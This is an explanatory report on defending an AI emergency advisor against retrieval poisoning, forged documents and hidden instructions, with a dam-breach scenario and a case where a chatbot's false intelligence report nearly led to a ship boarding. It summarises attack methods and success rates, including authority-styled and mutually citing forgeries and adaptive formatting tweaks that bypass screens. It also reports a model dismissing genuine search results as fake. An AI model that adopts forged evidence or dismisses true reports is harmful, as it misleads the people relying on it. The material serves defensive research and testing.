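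The documents a model reads during the emergency are a more immediate danger. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) note in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* that a single malicious retrieved passage can spoil an answer. Accidental errors can also spoil answers. *RAGStress* (2026) corrupted documents in four ways, including wrong numbers and contradictions, and gave them to five models with multiple-choice questions. The main effects on accuracy ranged from 10 to 71 percentage points.

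### One false document in a research task

Deep research agents are AI systems that plan a series of searches, take notes on what they find and write a long report. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often a false document changes the report's conclusion.

1. They took 100 research tasks from an existing benchmark and had a model invent a specific false conclusion for each. One was that a chemistry program had gained a feature that 92% of research groups in the field now used. People checked every conclusion against authoritative sources to make sure it was false.
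2. The model wrote documents supporting each conclusion, in four styles and under the names of invented institutions of high, medium or low standing. After filtering, 5,933 documents remained.
3. The researchers placed some of these among the material that an agent would search.
4. A second check counted how many reports endorsed the false conclusion. Reports that only mentioned it, or refuted it, did not count.

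The researchers tested seven configurations. Six combined one of two open-source agent programs, DeerFlow and WebThinker, with one of three language models. The seventh was Google's Gemini Deep Research. Without false documents, no report from the six open-source configurations reached the false conclusion. With one false document available, 54.7% did on average. Adding more false documents raised the average only slightly, to a peak of 61.0% with three and 58.3% with five. Gemini's reports reached the false conclusion 27% of the time with one false document and 54% with three.

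The researchers then varied one thing at a time. These are averages for the six open-source configurations:

| What varied | Reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| Place in the search results | First 66.2%, spread out 65.5%, last 64.5% |
| Standing of the institution | High 61.0%, medium 57.7%, low 46.2% |
| Style | Research paper 61.0%, blog 53.0%, news article 44.0%, social media post 37.5% |
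| When the agent met the documents | First search 40.5%, during research 44.2%, just before writing 85.5% |

The agents did not treat a low search rank as a reason for doubt. They responded more strongly to style than to the institution's standing. Gemini was much more sensitive to standing, with 54% adoption for high-standing institutions and 8% for low-standing ones. Someone forging news of a dam breach would probably imitate an official bulletin, a style the study did not include.

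Timing matters most for the dam, because the newest report often arrives just before the advisor makes its recommendation. An agent that reads a false document early may still find something that contradicts it. The advisor should therefore recheck whatever arrived last, although this is when staff have the least time.

An agent has to find a false document before it can adopt the document's conclusion. With the model Intern-S1-Pro, WebThinker found at least one false document in 72% of tasks and adopted the false conclusion in 76% of those, or 55% of all tasks. DeerFlow found one in 94% of tasks and adopted the conclusion in 81% of those, or 76% of all tasks. Most of the gap between the two programs therefore came from how often they found false documents. An agent that looks safer because its searches miss false documents may also miss true ones.

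### Why a model accepts what it would reject

Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with access to search all judged it false. Three of those five were the models that ran the open-source agents, so the same model could judge a document false when asked about it directly and then endorse its conclusion in a report.

The likely reason is that writing a report is a different task. The agent is working on a question about chemistry or finance, and nothing prompts it to check whether each document is true. When the researchers inspected WebThinker's records, they found that false evidence from an early search reappeared during the final writing. By that stage, an agent may be working from its own notes, which can include a claim without the reasons to doubt it.

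The experiment may overstate the risk in some ways and understate it in others. The researchers put the documents where the agents would look, whereas a real forger must first get a page into the search results. The tasks were not emergencies. Many of the false conclusions concerned things that do not exist, so there may have been no page to contradict them, and agents might adopt fewer false conclusions on well-covered subjects. But the filter removed every document that any of the five models accepted, so the agents saw only forgeries that a direct question could expose.

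Asking a model directly whether a claim is true does not always work. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote 4,800 false claims with supporting evidence and asked seven models how far they believed each claim, from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). The evidence raised the scores by 93.0% on average. On the hardest claims, GPT-5's score rose from 1.94 without evidence to 3.91 with it. First drafts of the evidence had almost no effect and slightly lowered GPT-5's score, but the evidence was persuasive after three rounds of revision. A town that tests its AI advisor with crude forgeries could therefore wrongly conclude that the advisor is safe.

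The change in belief also affected advice. Wan and colleagues gave GPT-5 the same 800 requests for advice with and without the false evidence, and 29% of its suggestions changed, often from waiting for confirmation to acting at once. Newer models may resist false evidence better.

The two studies' results may differ because the five models that caught the false documents could search for other evidence, while those in *The Facade of Truth* rated each claim from the evidence supplied with it. A model asked whether a report of a breach looks convincing is also limited to what it was given. It needs to check evidence outside the report, such as the water level at the next gauge.

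Repeating a question to check that a model answers consistently does little to show how it will answer after reading a false document. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) picked 995 questions that a model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. After they added misleading context, its accuracy fell to 33.8%.

### Search agents and manipulated pages

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (June 2026), Chen, Ren and colleagues tested agents that give shorter answers. They put 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology to 13 models, and replaced one to three of the ten search results with manipulated pages promoting a particular product or service. The manipulation succeeded if the agent recommended that product or service. The success rate averaged 13.4%, ranging from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash.

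This rate is far below 54.7%, but the two rates measure different things. An unknown product has to displace established products described in the other search results, while an invented chemistry feature may face no competing claim. A false report of a dam breach could resemble either case, depending on whether the dam's operator has published anything that evening.

False evidence succeeded far more often than hidden instructions. Instructions hidden in a page succeeded in 0.3% of cases on average. A single page that seemed to come from an authority succeeded in 14.2%, several apparently independent pages succeeded in 24.8%, and pages that cited one another succeeded in 37.2%.

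The number of different sources also mattered. One, two and three apparently independent pages misled Gemini 3 Flash in 39%, 55% and 77% of cases, while extra copies of the same page made almost no difference. Zhu and colleagues found little gain after the first document, possibly because their documents shared a style, whereas Chen and colleagues combined an institution, a news site and a forum. Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a table swayed models, so it would be unwise to assume that an advisor will ignore copies.

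The models that resisted best had different weaknesses. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues asked two of them to recommend add-ons for OpenClaw, a real AI assistant. With only genuine search results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 dismissed the program or its add-ons as fake or unsafe in eight of ten cases. GPT-5.4-mini gave sensible answers in all ten, but when the researchers added pages about an invented add-on, it recommended installing it every time. At the dam, an advisor like Claude might dismiss a real breach, and one like GPT might recommend evacuating the town because of a hoax.

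### Restricting the sources

The simplest defence is to let the model read only sources on an approved list, such as the dam's operator, the weather service and the town's own gauges. This keeps out pages a stranger posted an hour ago, but not official mistakes like the Walters Dam alarm.

A milder version keeps every source but ranks some lower. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies each document's similarity to the question by a reliability score for its type of source. Suppose a forged post has a similarity of 0.9 and posts have a reliability of 0.3, while the operator's page has a similarity of 0.6 and a reliability of 1. The post scores 0.27 and the page 0.6, so the model receives the operator's page first. In a small test on 120 health documents, the method reduced retrieval of adversarial pages. However, a resident's true post with the same similarity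 as the forged one would also score 0.27.

*In RAG We Trust?* (2026) retrieved exactly three passages in every test, so it could not show whether retrieving more would help true documents outweigh false ones. An earlier version recommended retrieving more documents and using more varied sources, but the current version withdraws the advice for this reason.

### Checking the claims that decide the outcome

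Zhu and colleagues tried two defences on DeerFlow. In the first, they added a paragraph to the task instructing the agent to treat what it found as unverified and to use a decisive claim only if a primary source or independent reliable sources supported it. In the second, they gave the finished report to another agent, which picked out the important claims, searched for evidence on each, and corrected, qualified or removed those that failed this check.

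| Defence | Lowest adoption among the three models | Highest (Intern-S1-Pro each time) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 76% |
| Instruction to verify | 37% | 57% |
| Claim-by-claim check of the report | 20% | 58% |
| Both | 15% | 62% |

Using both defences worked best for two of the models. For Intern-S1-Pro, using both was slightly worse than using either defence alone, though a difference of four or five tasks in 100 could be due to chance. A warning prompt had similarly mixed results in Chen and colleagues' study, where it cut the success rate from 31.4% to 24.6% for one model and from 17.4% to 6.1% for another.

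The second agent used the same model as the first and searched the same material, including the false documents, so it could find the forgery again and count it as support. An advisor's checker should use sources that the forger probably cannot reach. For a reported dam breach, this means a primary source: the dam keeper on her usual number, a securely connected gauge, the camera or an inspector.

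A full report may contain dozens of claims, but only a few affect the decision. If each check takes 20 seconds, checking only "the dam has broken" saves almost ten minutes compared with checking 30 claims one after another. Staff can list the decisive claims before the flood, because these depend on the actions that the advisor can recommend.

A rule that requires a primary source should not treat an unconfirmed claim as false. For example, the resident's call raised the probability of a breach to 17%, assuming no forger. Suppose a primary source would confirm a real breach within ten minutes in 60% of cases, and would never confirm a false one. If ten minutes pass without confirmation, the likelihood ratio is 0.4 and the probability falls to about 7.5%, which is too low to evacuate but high enough to send the inspector.

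Wan and colleagues tried another kind of check, in which a second model reads the evidence first and attaches a warning about what the evidence seems designed to make the reader believe. The warnings lowered belief in false claims by 8.4% to 40.9%. With the most effective warnings, GPT-5's belief score for the hardest claims fell from 3.91 to 2.81, still well above its score of 1.94 without any evidence. A genuine call for help is also meant to persuade, so before using such warnings a town should measure how far they lower belief in true reports.

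### Keeping instructions apart from data

A language model receives both its operator's instructions and the documents as text, so it can mistake a sentence in a document for an instruction. The first protection is to mark where each document begins and ends, and to use a model trained to follow only the operator's instructions.

That training can fail, so the system should also limit the harm done if the model follows an instruction in a document. The model that reads outside documents should not be able to send alerts, change settings or contact anyone. It can fill in a form with fixed fields, such as who saw what, where and when, and an ordinary program can reject anything that does not fit. A document could still lead the model to fill in the form wrongly, but it could not directly make the system order an evacuation.

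Models seem to have improved at ignoring malicious instructions in documents. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) reports that placing such an instruction in the last of ten documents cut the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small older model, from 64% to 12%. The 0.3% success rate in Chen and colleagues' study is far more reassuring, although an attacker who studies one particular advisor may succeed more often than the attacks in a standard test.

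Genuine emergency documents also contain many instructions. "Everyone in downtown Newport must leave now" is the mayor's order to residents, and a filter that deleted every command would delete it. The advisor should report that the mayor has told people to leave, rather than obey the sentence or ignore it. Separating instructions from data does not protect the model from false statements, because statements are part of the data it is supposed to read.

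### Answering from each document separately

If a model reads ten documents together, one of them can affect how it interprets the other nine. Xiang and colleagues proposed a method, RobustRAG, that prevents this.

1. It splits the documents into small groups, or takes them one at a time.
2. The model answers the question from each group without seeing the others, or replies that it does not know.
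3. A program combines the answers so that a few malicious ones have limited influence.

Free-text answers are hard to combine because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG can count keywords instead of whole answers. A town can avoid the problem by allowing only three answers about the dam: standing, broken or unknown.

Suppose seven documents lead to the answer "standing" and three to "broken". If a forger alters one of the seven to support "broken", the vote becomes 6 to 4 and the answer is still "standing". Altering a second produces a 5 to 5 tie. Adding documents is less efficient, because each new one raises the count for "broken" without lowering the count for "standing", so the forger would need four to produce a tie. But if the search returns only ten documents, each addition pushes one out, and pushing out an honest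 "standing" document has the same effect as altering it.

If the lead is large enough, the answer is guaranteed not to change, whatever text a given number of malicious documents contain. In tests, Xiang and colleagues reduced the success rate of attacks from over 90% to about 10%. On one set of questions, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly when nobody had tampered with the documents, and could guarantee a correct answer to 38% under attack.

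The guarantee requires useful honest documents to outnumber malicious ones, and in a data void they may not. Suppose a search for the dam returns ten pages. Seven cover its history and fishing permits, so the model answers "unknown" from those. One is the operator's latest update, and two are forged reports that the dam is broken. Hardly anyone else has written about the dam that night, so two forgeries are enough for "broken" to win by 2 to 1.

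Voting can also reject the truth even when no document is forged. Suppose the dam breaks at 21:00. Five minutes later, the search finds seven pages from that afternoon that correctly described the dam as holding, and one post by a resident who has just watched it give way. The vote is 7 to 1 that the dam is standing. Counting only observations made after 21:00 would remove the outdated pages but leave only the resident's vote.

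Voting loses some correct answers even in ordinary use. Shen and colleagues compared three methods on one set of questions, using GPT-4o-mini and ten documents. The last column shows accuracy when the top-ranked document contains a malicious instruction.

| Method | Nothing forged | One malicious document |
|---|---|---|
| Read all the documents together | 77% | 49% |
| RobustRAG | 71% | 68% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% |

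With no forged documents, RobustRAG scored 61.2 out of 100 for writing short biographies, compared with 81 when the model read all the documents together. Reducing the answers to keywords had lost much of the detail. ReliabilityRAG, by Shen and colleagues, avoids most of that loss, scoring 80.1 for the biographies. It also answers from each document separately, but then looks for the largest group of documents whose answers do not contradict one another and gives the model that whole group. If two groups are equally large, it chooses the one with higher-ranked documents.

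ReliabilityRAG depends on finding contradictions, so it has little defence against a false claim that no other document mentions. If a forged notice says that the south bridge is closed and no other page refers to the bridge, ReliabilityRAG finds no contradiction and keeps the notice. Its guarantee also assumes that at most a fifth of the documents are malicious. Later work makes similar assumptions. For example, *PRA-RAG* (2026) by default tests its method on eight retrieved texts, one of them poisoned.

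### What the defences do to a true early report

Early news of a real disaster often comes from a single source. Suppose the resident who saw the dam break at 21:00 is the only witness who has posted, and her report goes through each defence in turn.

| Defence | Extra time | What happens to her report |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted sources | None on the night | The model never reads it |
| Claim-by-claim check | A search and at least one model call for each claim | The checker finds no support, so it qualifies or removes the claim |
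| Primary source for decisive claims | Seconds for a working gauge or camera, longer for a phone call or a visit | It waits for confirmation |
| Instructions kept apart from data | Almost none | It gets through, unless a crude filter deletes "get out now" |
| Separate answers and a vote | One model call per document, which can run at the same time, and one more for the final answer | Older pages outvote it |

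ReliabilityRAG also compares every pair of answers, or 45 pairs for ten documents. The comparisons need only a small, fast model, so the delay may be acceptable for a town that has half an hour. The lost report is a more serious problem than the delay. RobustRAG lost six correct answers in 100 in a test where several documents could often answer the question, and the loss would probably be greater when only one can.

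The town can limit this drawback by applying the strict defences only to drastic steps. A claim that fails them can still justify sending the inspector, so the system should keep the claim, record why it failed, and check it again whenever a new observation arrives. A second witness at 21:08, for example, could change the result.

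## Passing the assessment to the person who decides

An AI system can add a false claim when it explains what its inputs mean, even if the inputs are sound. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report claimed that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) revealed that an analyst had produced the report using a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. The table follows the sequence in The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* and adds, for each stage, a check that could have stopped the error.

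| Stage | What happened | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest | Read the manifest's entry for the cargo |
| Conclusion | The chatbot answered that the cargo was nuclear weapons components | Ask which passage in the evidence supports this |
| Formatting | The analyst used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report | Mark the claim as a chatbot's inference |
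| Distribution | Commanders treated the report as accurate | Ask the command that supplied the original intelligence whether it supports the claim |
| Preparation | Boarding teams got ready and aircraft took off | Examine the evidence behind the report, as officials finally did before halting the operation |

Accounts differ on how the chatbot got its material. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst fed it a mix of public information and secret intercepts, while Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* says the chatbot itself combined the two. An analyst who chose the documents could easily have reread them. If the chatbot searched government files, the analyst may never have seen what it used.

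The whole story rests on unnamed sources. Four told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship, but only two mentioned a boarding party and only two mentioned the aircraft, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. The Pentagon and the command involved did not respond to CNN, and CNN could not find out what the cargo really was. The other news reports repeat CNN's, so together they count as one source. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* points out that it is also unclear which checks the military applied before the report reached the boarding teams.

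None of these accounts mentions outside deception. The false claim came from inside the chain, so checking the inputs for forgery would not have caught it.

### What a usable assessment contains

An assessment should separate observations from inferences. "Gauge 1 read 9.0 metres at 21:04" is an observation, and "the dam has broken" is an inference from it. A reader who gets only the inference can't tell whether to doubt the gauge or the reasoning.

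Each claim should also link to the original reading, recording or message rather than another summary, because details change in retelling. For example, TechRadar reported in its headline that the ship was carrying nuclear arms, although CNN's sources spoke of components.

The assessment should mark what AI wrote. According to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, the analyst's report used the standard format that military officials trust, which made a chatbot's guess look like the work of an intelligence service. Marking individual claims is more useful than putting one label at the top of the page, especially if each mark shows whether a person has checked the claim. Readers will stop noticing the label if nearly every document carries it, and TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million US defence personnel had used the department's AI platform within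 five months.

The conclusion needs a number, because readers may interpret words as differently as Samet's captains did. The number needs its main assumptions beside it, along with any missing or conflicting evidence and what would change the conclusion. Here is a short assessment for the dam, using the two gauges that share a radio link:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Recommendation at 21:10 | Evacuate now |
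| Conclusion (inferred) | 30% chance that the dam has broken. The town's threshold for evacuating is 10% |
| Observations | Gauge 1 raised the alarm at 21:04 and gauge 2 at 21:05 (link to readings) |
| Main assumptions | The chance of a breach was 1% before the alarms. A fault in the shared link sets off both alarms on 2% of similar nights. Nobody has forged the readings |
| Missing evidence | The camera shows nothing in the dark. The dam keeper has not answered two calls |
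| Conflicting evidence | A resident's photo shows the dam standing at 20:40, before the alarms (link to original) |
| What would change this | If the operator turns on the floodlights and the camera shows an intact dam, 4%. If it shows a breach, 98% |
| Who wrote what | A program calculated the probabilities. A language model described the photo, and nobody has checked the description |

Listing the assumptions lets other people correct them. For example, a technician may know that the radio link has been failing more often than usual. If the fault sets off both alarms on 4% of similar nights instead of 2%, the probability of a breach falls to 18%. That probability drops below the threshold only if the fault sets off both alarms on more than about 8% of such nights. A 1% chance that someone forged both alarms would lower the original 30% probability to 23%. The recommendation to evacuate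 therefore holds even if the estimates are fairly inaccurate, which is useful to know when there is no time to settle the exact figures.

A neat form can also make a bad assessment look good, as it did with the ship. An ordinary program should therefore reject any entry under "Observations" that has no link to a reading, message or file. Staff still have to open the links, at least for the claims the decision depends on.

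### Whether people follow AI advice too much or too little

People can rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies (automation bias) or reject its advice when they should follow it (algorithm aversion).

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) looked for both in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Their paper, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, appeared in a journal in 2024.

1. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide, from the shape of its wings and tail, whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary.
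2. In most trials, they then received advice from what the researchers described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, with either extensive testing and training or training still under way. The advice was right or wrong at random.
3. They could keep their answer or change it.

People with a moderate background in AI, measured by knowledge, familiarity and experience combined, relied on the AI most. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. A short introduction to AI might therefore make staff rely on an advisor more, though the experiment compared different people and did not train anyone. People who had got every practice aircraft wrong also changed their answers more often after AI advice, more than 25% of the time compared with 18% for those who had got them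 all right.

Some of the advice was correct, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. A later study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), separates good changes from bad ones. It compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, who were given the same task, with 702 people from the earlier experiment who had attended university and were no older than 25. In the easier trials with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, and the comparison group did so 9.0% of the time. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and background in AI.

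Military training may explain the gap, but the study can't establish this because the cadets took part in 2025 and the public in 2022, before ChatGPT had made AI familiar to most people. The cadets paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6% when it had not, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. An assessment should therefore include how the adviser has performed in tests.

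Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make algorithm aversion by far the more common mistake. That figure is probably too high. The paper describes it as covering only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but the totals, 1,592 trials for the public and 516 for the cadets, are close to the number of all the easier trials with AI advice. If the figure does cover all of those trials, it counts people who were right from the start, and kept their answer when the AI agreed, as having rejected its advice.

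### How time pressure changes reliance

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested how people used AI advice on a pathology task, with and without time pressure. The average weight that 28 participants gave to the advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under pressure. The increase was modest and the group was small, and giving more weight to advice is harmful only when the advice is wrong.

*Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025), a review of 51 studies, describes an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which participants disagreed with incorrect AI predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. The extra time made a large difference, but even with 25 seconds people accepted a third of the errors.

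Rastogi and colleagues proposed giving people more time when the AI's confidence is low and less when it is high. That works if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. If the AI is overconfident when it is wrong, as SAPEA warns current models may be, the reviewer would have the least time to catch its worst mistakes. For the dam, it would be safer to set the review time by how much harm the recommended step could do and how soon the water could arrive.

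Pressure can also come from an organisation. The Indian Express reports that intelligence officials told CNN that AI had increased the pressure on analysts to produce and share reports faster. Știrile ProTV adds that several sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without questioning them enough. This is only their impression, and the cadets' results give some reason to doubt that young people in the military are especially trusting.

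### What a human reviewer needs

Many organisations treat a "human in the loop", a person who must approve what a system recommends, as a safeguard. In the case of the Chinese ship, several people were in the loop. An analyst read the chatbot's answer and commanders read the report, yet the preparations went ahead until officials looked at the underlying evidence. One of CNN's sources complained of "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths in AI-assisted targeting.

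A reviewer can do more harm than good. Suppose the advisor recommends evacuation on 100 nights when the probability of a breach is 17%, as it was after the resident's call. The dam is standing on 83 of those nights. A reviewer who rejects 67% of the false alarms prevents about 56 needless evacuations, each a loss of 1. But each real breach she dismisses is a loss of 9, so if she rejects seven of the 17 true alarms, the town loses 63, which is more than the 56 she saved. If she has less time and rejects only 48% of the false alarms, her review does net harm once she rejects five true ones. The 67% and 48% rates come from a different task, so a town would have to measure its own reviewers.

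The reviewer needs enough time to check something. If the water would take 30 minutes to arrive, residents need 20 minutes to get clear, and sending the alert takes three, she has at most seven minutes. The town also has to decide beforehand what happens if she does not answer by then. At a 30% chance of a breach, the alert should go out unless she stops it. An attacker who can block her phone could exploit either default, causing a needless evacuation if the alert goes out without her answer or preventing a necessary one if it does not. She therefore needs a deputy and a second way to reply.

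The decision-maker's workload matters too. If a proper check takes three minutes, she can do 20 in an hour. If an advisor sends her 60 recommendations an hour, she will approve many without checking them.

She also needs evidence that the advisor did not write. If she sees only its summary, her approval makes it barely more likely that the summary is right. In 1983, Petrov could ask the radar operators what they had registered. At the dam, the reviewer should be able to open the raw gauge readings and call the dam keeper. Recording her own estimate before seeing the advisor's may also help, because it makes any disagreement visible. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the most effective remedies for automation bias made people verify the output independently, while explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust.

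She should have the authority to do more than approve or reject recommendations, because she may need to order another check, or to start an evacuation when the advisor has recommended nothing. A person who sees only alarms cannot catch a breach that the advisor has missed. Experiments like those with the aircraft do not measure this failure, because participants always decided before receiving advice and could change their answers only afterwards.

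Written procedures can prevent a reviewer from using their formal authority. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to three deaths. People were involved, but established practice favoured the automated settings. If a town's rules require staff to follow the advisor unless they can prove it wrong, staff will seldom have time to overrule it.

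Finally, the reviewer has to be competent, and requiring a person to review every recommendation does not ensure that. Kosack and Krüger note in *Human-AI Collaboration in Cognitive Warfare* that human control can fail through limits of competence, information or psychology. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that a note identifying one target as a school was missed. In the same article, a former official named Shanahan recalls that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for targeting jobs.

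### When the system is the better judge

People under stress also make serious mistakes without bad advice from AI. On 22 December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two US Navy jets returning from Yemen for anti-ship missiles and fired at them, according to Task & Purpose. One missile destroyed a jet after its crew had begun to escape, and another came close to the second jet. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the radio call that followed: "Stop shooting at us." According to the Washington Times (2025), the investigation found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent".

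That case does not show that an automated system would have done better, but the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 comes closer. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A rule that let people overrule the system would not have helped, because the crew's mistake was to overrule it.

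A well-tested system can therefore be a better filter than a tired officer, particularly for a task it has performed many times under similar conditions. But its reliability also weakens the human check, because reviewers may be less prepared for an error when errors are rare. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

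However, dam breaches are too rare to provide much of a test record, and a deceiver can create conditions that the tests did not cover. Kosack and Krüger warn that decoys could trigger false alerts in a fully automatic system for detecting disinformation, and they argue for human control partly for this reason. Their system exists only as a design, so they have not measured how well people would spot the decoys. But a person with a working phone can make checks that a decoy's maker may not have planned for, such as calling a farmer who lives beside the dam.

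The case for human review is therefore strongest for drastic steps, when there is time to look at separate evidence, and much weaker for minor ones. The town can let the advisor wake the bus drivers and send the inspector without asking anyone, so the reviewer can spend her seven minutes on the evacuation.

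## Testing the system before and during use

A town can test its advisor on simulated emergencies in which the testers know the truth. They should measure how many false inputs the advisor accepts, how many true inputs it rejects, how much delay its checks add, whether its stated probabilities are accurate, and how good the final decisions are.

### Why one figure is not enough

Suppose testers give two filters the same 1,000 reports of a breach, 100 true and 900 false. The town evacuates whenever a filter accepts a report. As before, a needless evacuation counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed breach as 9.

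| Filter | False reports accepted | True reports rejected | Cost of needless evacuations | Cost of missed breaches | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90 (10%) | 5 (5%) | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Strict | 18 (2%) | 20 (20%) | 18 | 180 | 198 |

The strict filter accepts a fifth as many false reports, but its decisions lead to 47% more harm. Delay could widen the gap. If the delay from its extra checks added 1 unit of harm in each of the 80 breaches that it let through, its total harm would rise to 278.

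If we ignore delay, the strict filter is better when less than about 5.6% of reports are true. With 100 true reports among 10,000, for example, its total loss from errors would be 378, compared with 1,035 for the lenient filter. Exercises usually contain far more breaches than real life does, so testers should measure the two error rates in the exercise and use them to calculate the loss for a realistic mix of reports.

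*GuardRAG* (2026) proposes a filter for the documents that a language model retrieves. The paper measures how many forged documents the filter removes, how many genuine ones it wrongly removes, and how accurate the final answer is. It counts an answer as correct if it contains the words of the right answer, and an attack as successful if the answer contains the words the attacker wanted. The answer "A post claims the dam is broken, but the operator reports that it is standing" could therefore count as both correct and a successful attack. Restricting the advisor to a few fixed answers, as with RobustRAG, avoids this problem.

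Testers check calibration by grouping predictions with similar probabilities and counting how often the event happened. If the advisor gave a 30% chance of a breach in 200 runs and the dam broke in only 24 of them, or 12%, it overestimated the risk. Accuracy matters most near a decision threshold, but measuring a rate near 10% to within two percentage points takes about 860 runs. The town can get more data from common events, such as flooded roads. It should also tell the advisor how common breaches are in the test. If half the runs include one, an advisor that starts from a 1% chance will give probabilities that look much too low.

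An advisor can be well calibrated without being useful. If the dam breaks on 1% of nights, an advisor that gives a 1% chance every night is perfectly calibrated, but it never helps anyone decide what to do. Testers should therefore also compare the average losses from decisions made with and without the advisor. They should average over many runs because a good decision can turn out badly in any one of them.

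### A two-hour exercise

The exercise should run on a copy of the system that cannot send real alerts, since test data triggered NORAD's alarm in 1979 and a drill led to Hawaii's false missile alert. The dam's operator and the emergency services should know about the exercise in advance, and everyone involved needs a code word to signal that a real emergency has begun.

| Time | What happens | What the advisor and staff should do |
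|---|---|---|
| 19:00 | Heavy rain, normal gauge readings | Start from a 1% chance of a breach |
| 19:10 | A resident mistakes water going over the dam for a breach and phones | Call her back and send the inspector |
| 19:25 | Twelve accounts post the same forged video of a breach | Count them as one source and label the video "unverified" |
| 19:40 | The radio link fails and both gauges go silent | Report the loss and keep the same standard of proof for other inputs |
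| 20:00 | The testers read the advisor's log and plan new forgeries | Carry on, unaware of this |
| 20:15 | A forged message from the dam's operator says that the dam is safe | Ring the operator on a known number |
| 20:30 | The dam breaks and one witness phones | Call her back and evacuate if she passes the checks |
| 20:45 | The link returns and the gauges show a wave | Compare the readings with other sources |
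| 20:55 | The first caller says that she was wrong | Correct everything that relied on her report |

At 20:00 the testers change tactics. They see in the log that the advisor gave the videos little weight but relies on the operator, so they forge a message from the operator. The testers should know how the defences work, because a determined attacker may find out, but they should not have the passwords or signing keys.

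By 20:30, staff have dealt with one mistake and two forgeries, and may be too suspicious of a true report. The most important result is how long they take to order the evacuation after the witness calls.

The town also needs a version of the exercise in which the dam holds and the 20:30 caller is a hoaxer. Otherwise, staff may come to expect every exercise to end in an evacuation. Testers can run hundreds of variations through the software automatically and hold the full exercise with people for only a few.

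### Why a fixed set of attacks makes a defence look too strong

Developers often test a defence against a fixed set of attacks, and they can improve the defence until it stops all of them. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that such tests can overestimate security, because a well-resourced attacker who knows the defence will look for a way round it. In an adaptive test, the testers change their attacks in response to the defence, as such an attacker would.

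In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested their own defence both ways. The defence screens documents, ranks them by how trustworthy they seem, and then asks three language models from different companies for an answer. The table shows how often forged documents produced the attacker's answer on one set of questions.

| Attack | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
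| Fixed | 79% | 1% |
| Adaptive | 56% | 62% |

For the adaptive attack, the researchers changed only the formatting of the forged documents. All 500 documents they tried passed the screening, and the other two layers did not compensate. The defence may have done harm, possibly because it discarded genuine evidence. On a second set of questions, the defence made almost no difference (85% with it and 86% without).

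Using three models did not help much because all three read the same documents. When forged documents filled the search results, the models' agreement reached 96%, and the attack succeeded nearly 99% of the time. The researchers had calculated that the later layers would work as long as forged documents made up less than half of the results. In their tests, the limit ranged from 21% to 56%, depending on the collection of documents. Their attacker was mild, so a more capable one might do better.

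*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from CAISI, a centre within the US standards agency NIST, reports a similar gap for malicious instructions hidden in emails, files and websites. The strongest existing attack took control of an AI agent 11% of the time, while a new one that testers developed for the agent's model succeeded 81% of the time. They tested it on different tasks from the ones they used to develop it, which makes the result more convincing. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the system. The agent used a model from October 2024, so the 81% is a poor guide to current models.

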